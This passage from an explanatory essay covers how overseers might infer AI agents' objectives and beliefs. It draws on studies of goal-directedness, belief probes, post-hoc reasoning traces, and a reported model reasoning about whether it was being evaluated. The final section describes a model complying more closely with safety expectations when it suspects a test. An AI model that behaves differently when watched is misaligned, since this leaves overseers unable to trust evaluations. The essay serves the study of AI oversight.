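All the models had the same instructions and chose by the same rule, so an overseer should not assume that an agent that asks unusual questions has received unusual instructions. The models were not necessarily making mistakes either. De Lima and Yang point out that an open-ended interview need not lead to any particular decision, so the usual definition of the value of information does not determine which questions are best.

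The models' handling of repetition is harder to reconcile with the theory. A view should usually be less worth asking about if the participant has already confirmed a very similar one. When the prompt stated that repeated information was less valuable, one model's average score for such views fell from 0.82 to 0.26 once it was shown the interview so far. When the prompt did not mention repetition, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. An overseer who saw this model ask the same thing twice might suspect a hidden reason, when the prompt had simply not told the model that repeated information was less valuable.

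Agents also fail to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete task solutions in the agents' working environments. On one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent of cases. Good's theorem assumes that an agent will act on what it learns, and these agents often didn't. The researchers conclude that the agents struggle to react to unexpected information. But an agent that regarded using the solution as cheating would also ignore it. To separate the two explanations, an overseer could plant something equally useful but clearly permitted, such as a colleague's note about a known bug.

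An agent's search queries may be better evidence of its prior beliefs than of its objectives. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by Fan and colleagues, who found that more than half of the agents' queries came from the model's own reasoning and not from earlier search results. When a search found relevant evidence, the agents used it less than a third of the time. If an agent searches for a particular vulnerability, it may simply have guessed that the vulnerability was there.

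An agent may act without knowing its task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder at 400 points in simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The agents could ask what the task was, but some noted that it was missing and acted anyway, while others acted without mentioning it. Inverse reinforcement learning would still find a reward that fits these actions. An overseer could similarly remove an agent's instructions and see how many of its questions stay the same. Questions that do not change are poor evidence that the agent is pursuing what the user asked for.

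### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple case of an agent collecting something its task did not require. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, move through mazes towards a goal square. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and three-quarters of its unnecessary moves were towards it.

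An overseer should first check whether the key lay on one of the shortest routes, because picking it up would then cost nothing and reveal very little. If the model went out of its way, several explanations would fit:

| What could produce the detour | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It wants to reach the goal and thinks a door is in the way | It stops when told that there is no door |
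| It wants to reach the goal and keeps the key in case it is useful later | It stops when told that the task ends at the goal |
| It values having keys | It keeps taking detours when keys clearly have no use, up to some length |
| It moves towards keys out of habit | It loses interest when the same object has another name |

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. That resembles the last explanation but is hard to distinguish from the third, because a habit of moving towards keys and a small reward for keys would predict many of the same moves. Rajcic and Søgaard would say that the choice of description in such a case depends on the observer. The overseer can still measure how long a detour the model will take, which may be all they need to know.

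### Reading beliefs from inside the model

On a poster about the same study, Arghal and colleagues call behaviour alone "an incomplete basis for goal attribution". A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or behave well while pursuing a different goal. They accept Amin and Singh's result that experiments can in principle identify an objective, but think the result's assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. They therefore also looked at the model's internal states.

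The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to decode the contents of each maze square from the model's activations. The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time. For each move, the researchers then calculated the best route on both the decoded map and the real one. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were.

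An overseer needs this sort of evidence to tell the careful release agent from the pessimistic one, because the two asked identical questions and took identical actions. A probe that could read x from the agent's activations would show 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other. The maze results are not yet that precise. Probes make errors, and with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes match a wrong map by chance. Across mazes of different sizes, the real map also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging 87 per cent against 83. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurred map to one location for the agent and one for the goal.

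A follow-up study combined probes with inverse reinforcement learning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined 3,194 decisions by the same model in a maze with a key and a door. They estimated its beliefs from its activations and inferred from its actions how much it valued each situation. This let them divide the expected loss from each action into two parts:

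expected loss = [value of the best action given its beliefs − value of the action it took] + value of perfect information

The first part is what the model loses by not acting on its own beliefs, and the second is what it loses by not knowing the exact state. The first part averaged 0.47 and the second 0.21 when both were estimated before the model reasoned about its move, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 when both were estimated afterwards. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

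These figures depend on the inferred values, which predicted only 45.2 per cent of new actions after reasoning and 29.2 per cent before it. Random guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent, so an overseer could not rely on these values. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way. No utility function for reaching the goal explains those moves, and most of the methods in earlier sections assume that an agent acts at least approximately on its beliefs.

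Finding a belief in a model's activations also does not prove that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues could tell from one set of activations how settled the model's choice was. But when they edited those activations to steer the model towards a particular move, they succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than with a random edit of the same size.

### Stated reasons and recognised tests

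Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer may hope to find the model's objective in that text. Okcu and colleagues tested when the model made its choice by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to pick a move. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text also announced a choice at an identifiable point, and in nearly all of them the forced choice had stopped changing earlier. Reasons written after the forced choice stops changing may describe a decision the model has already made.

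The written reasoning still affects what the model does. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its first, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when it had been at least 95 per cent sure. The written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about how the model reaches a decision, but an overseer who reads a harmless reason for a search should still check it against what the agent does with the result.

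Models can also recognise tests. According to the news site Upstox, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and generally complied more closely with safety expectations when it suspected an evaluation. Anthropic did not think this had hidden important problems in the model. But because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, even a perfect record of its questions under test fits both an agent that is always careful and one that is careful only when it suspects it is being tested.
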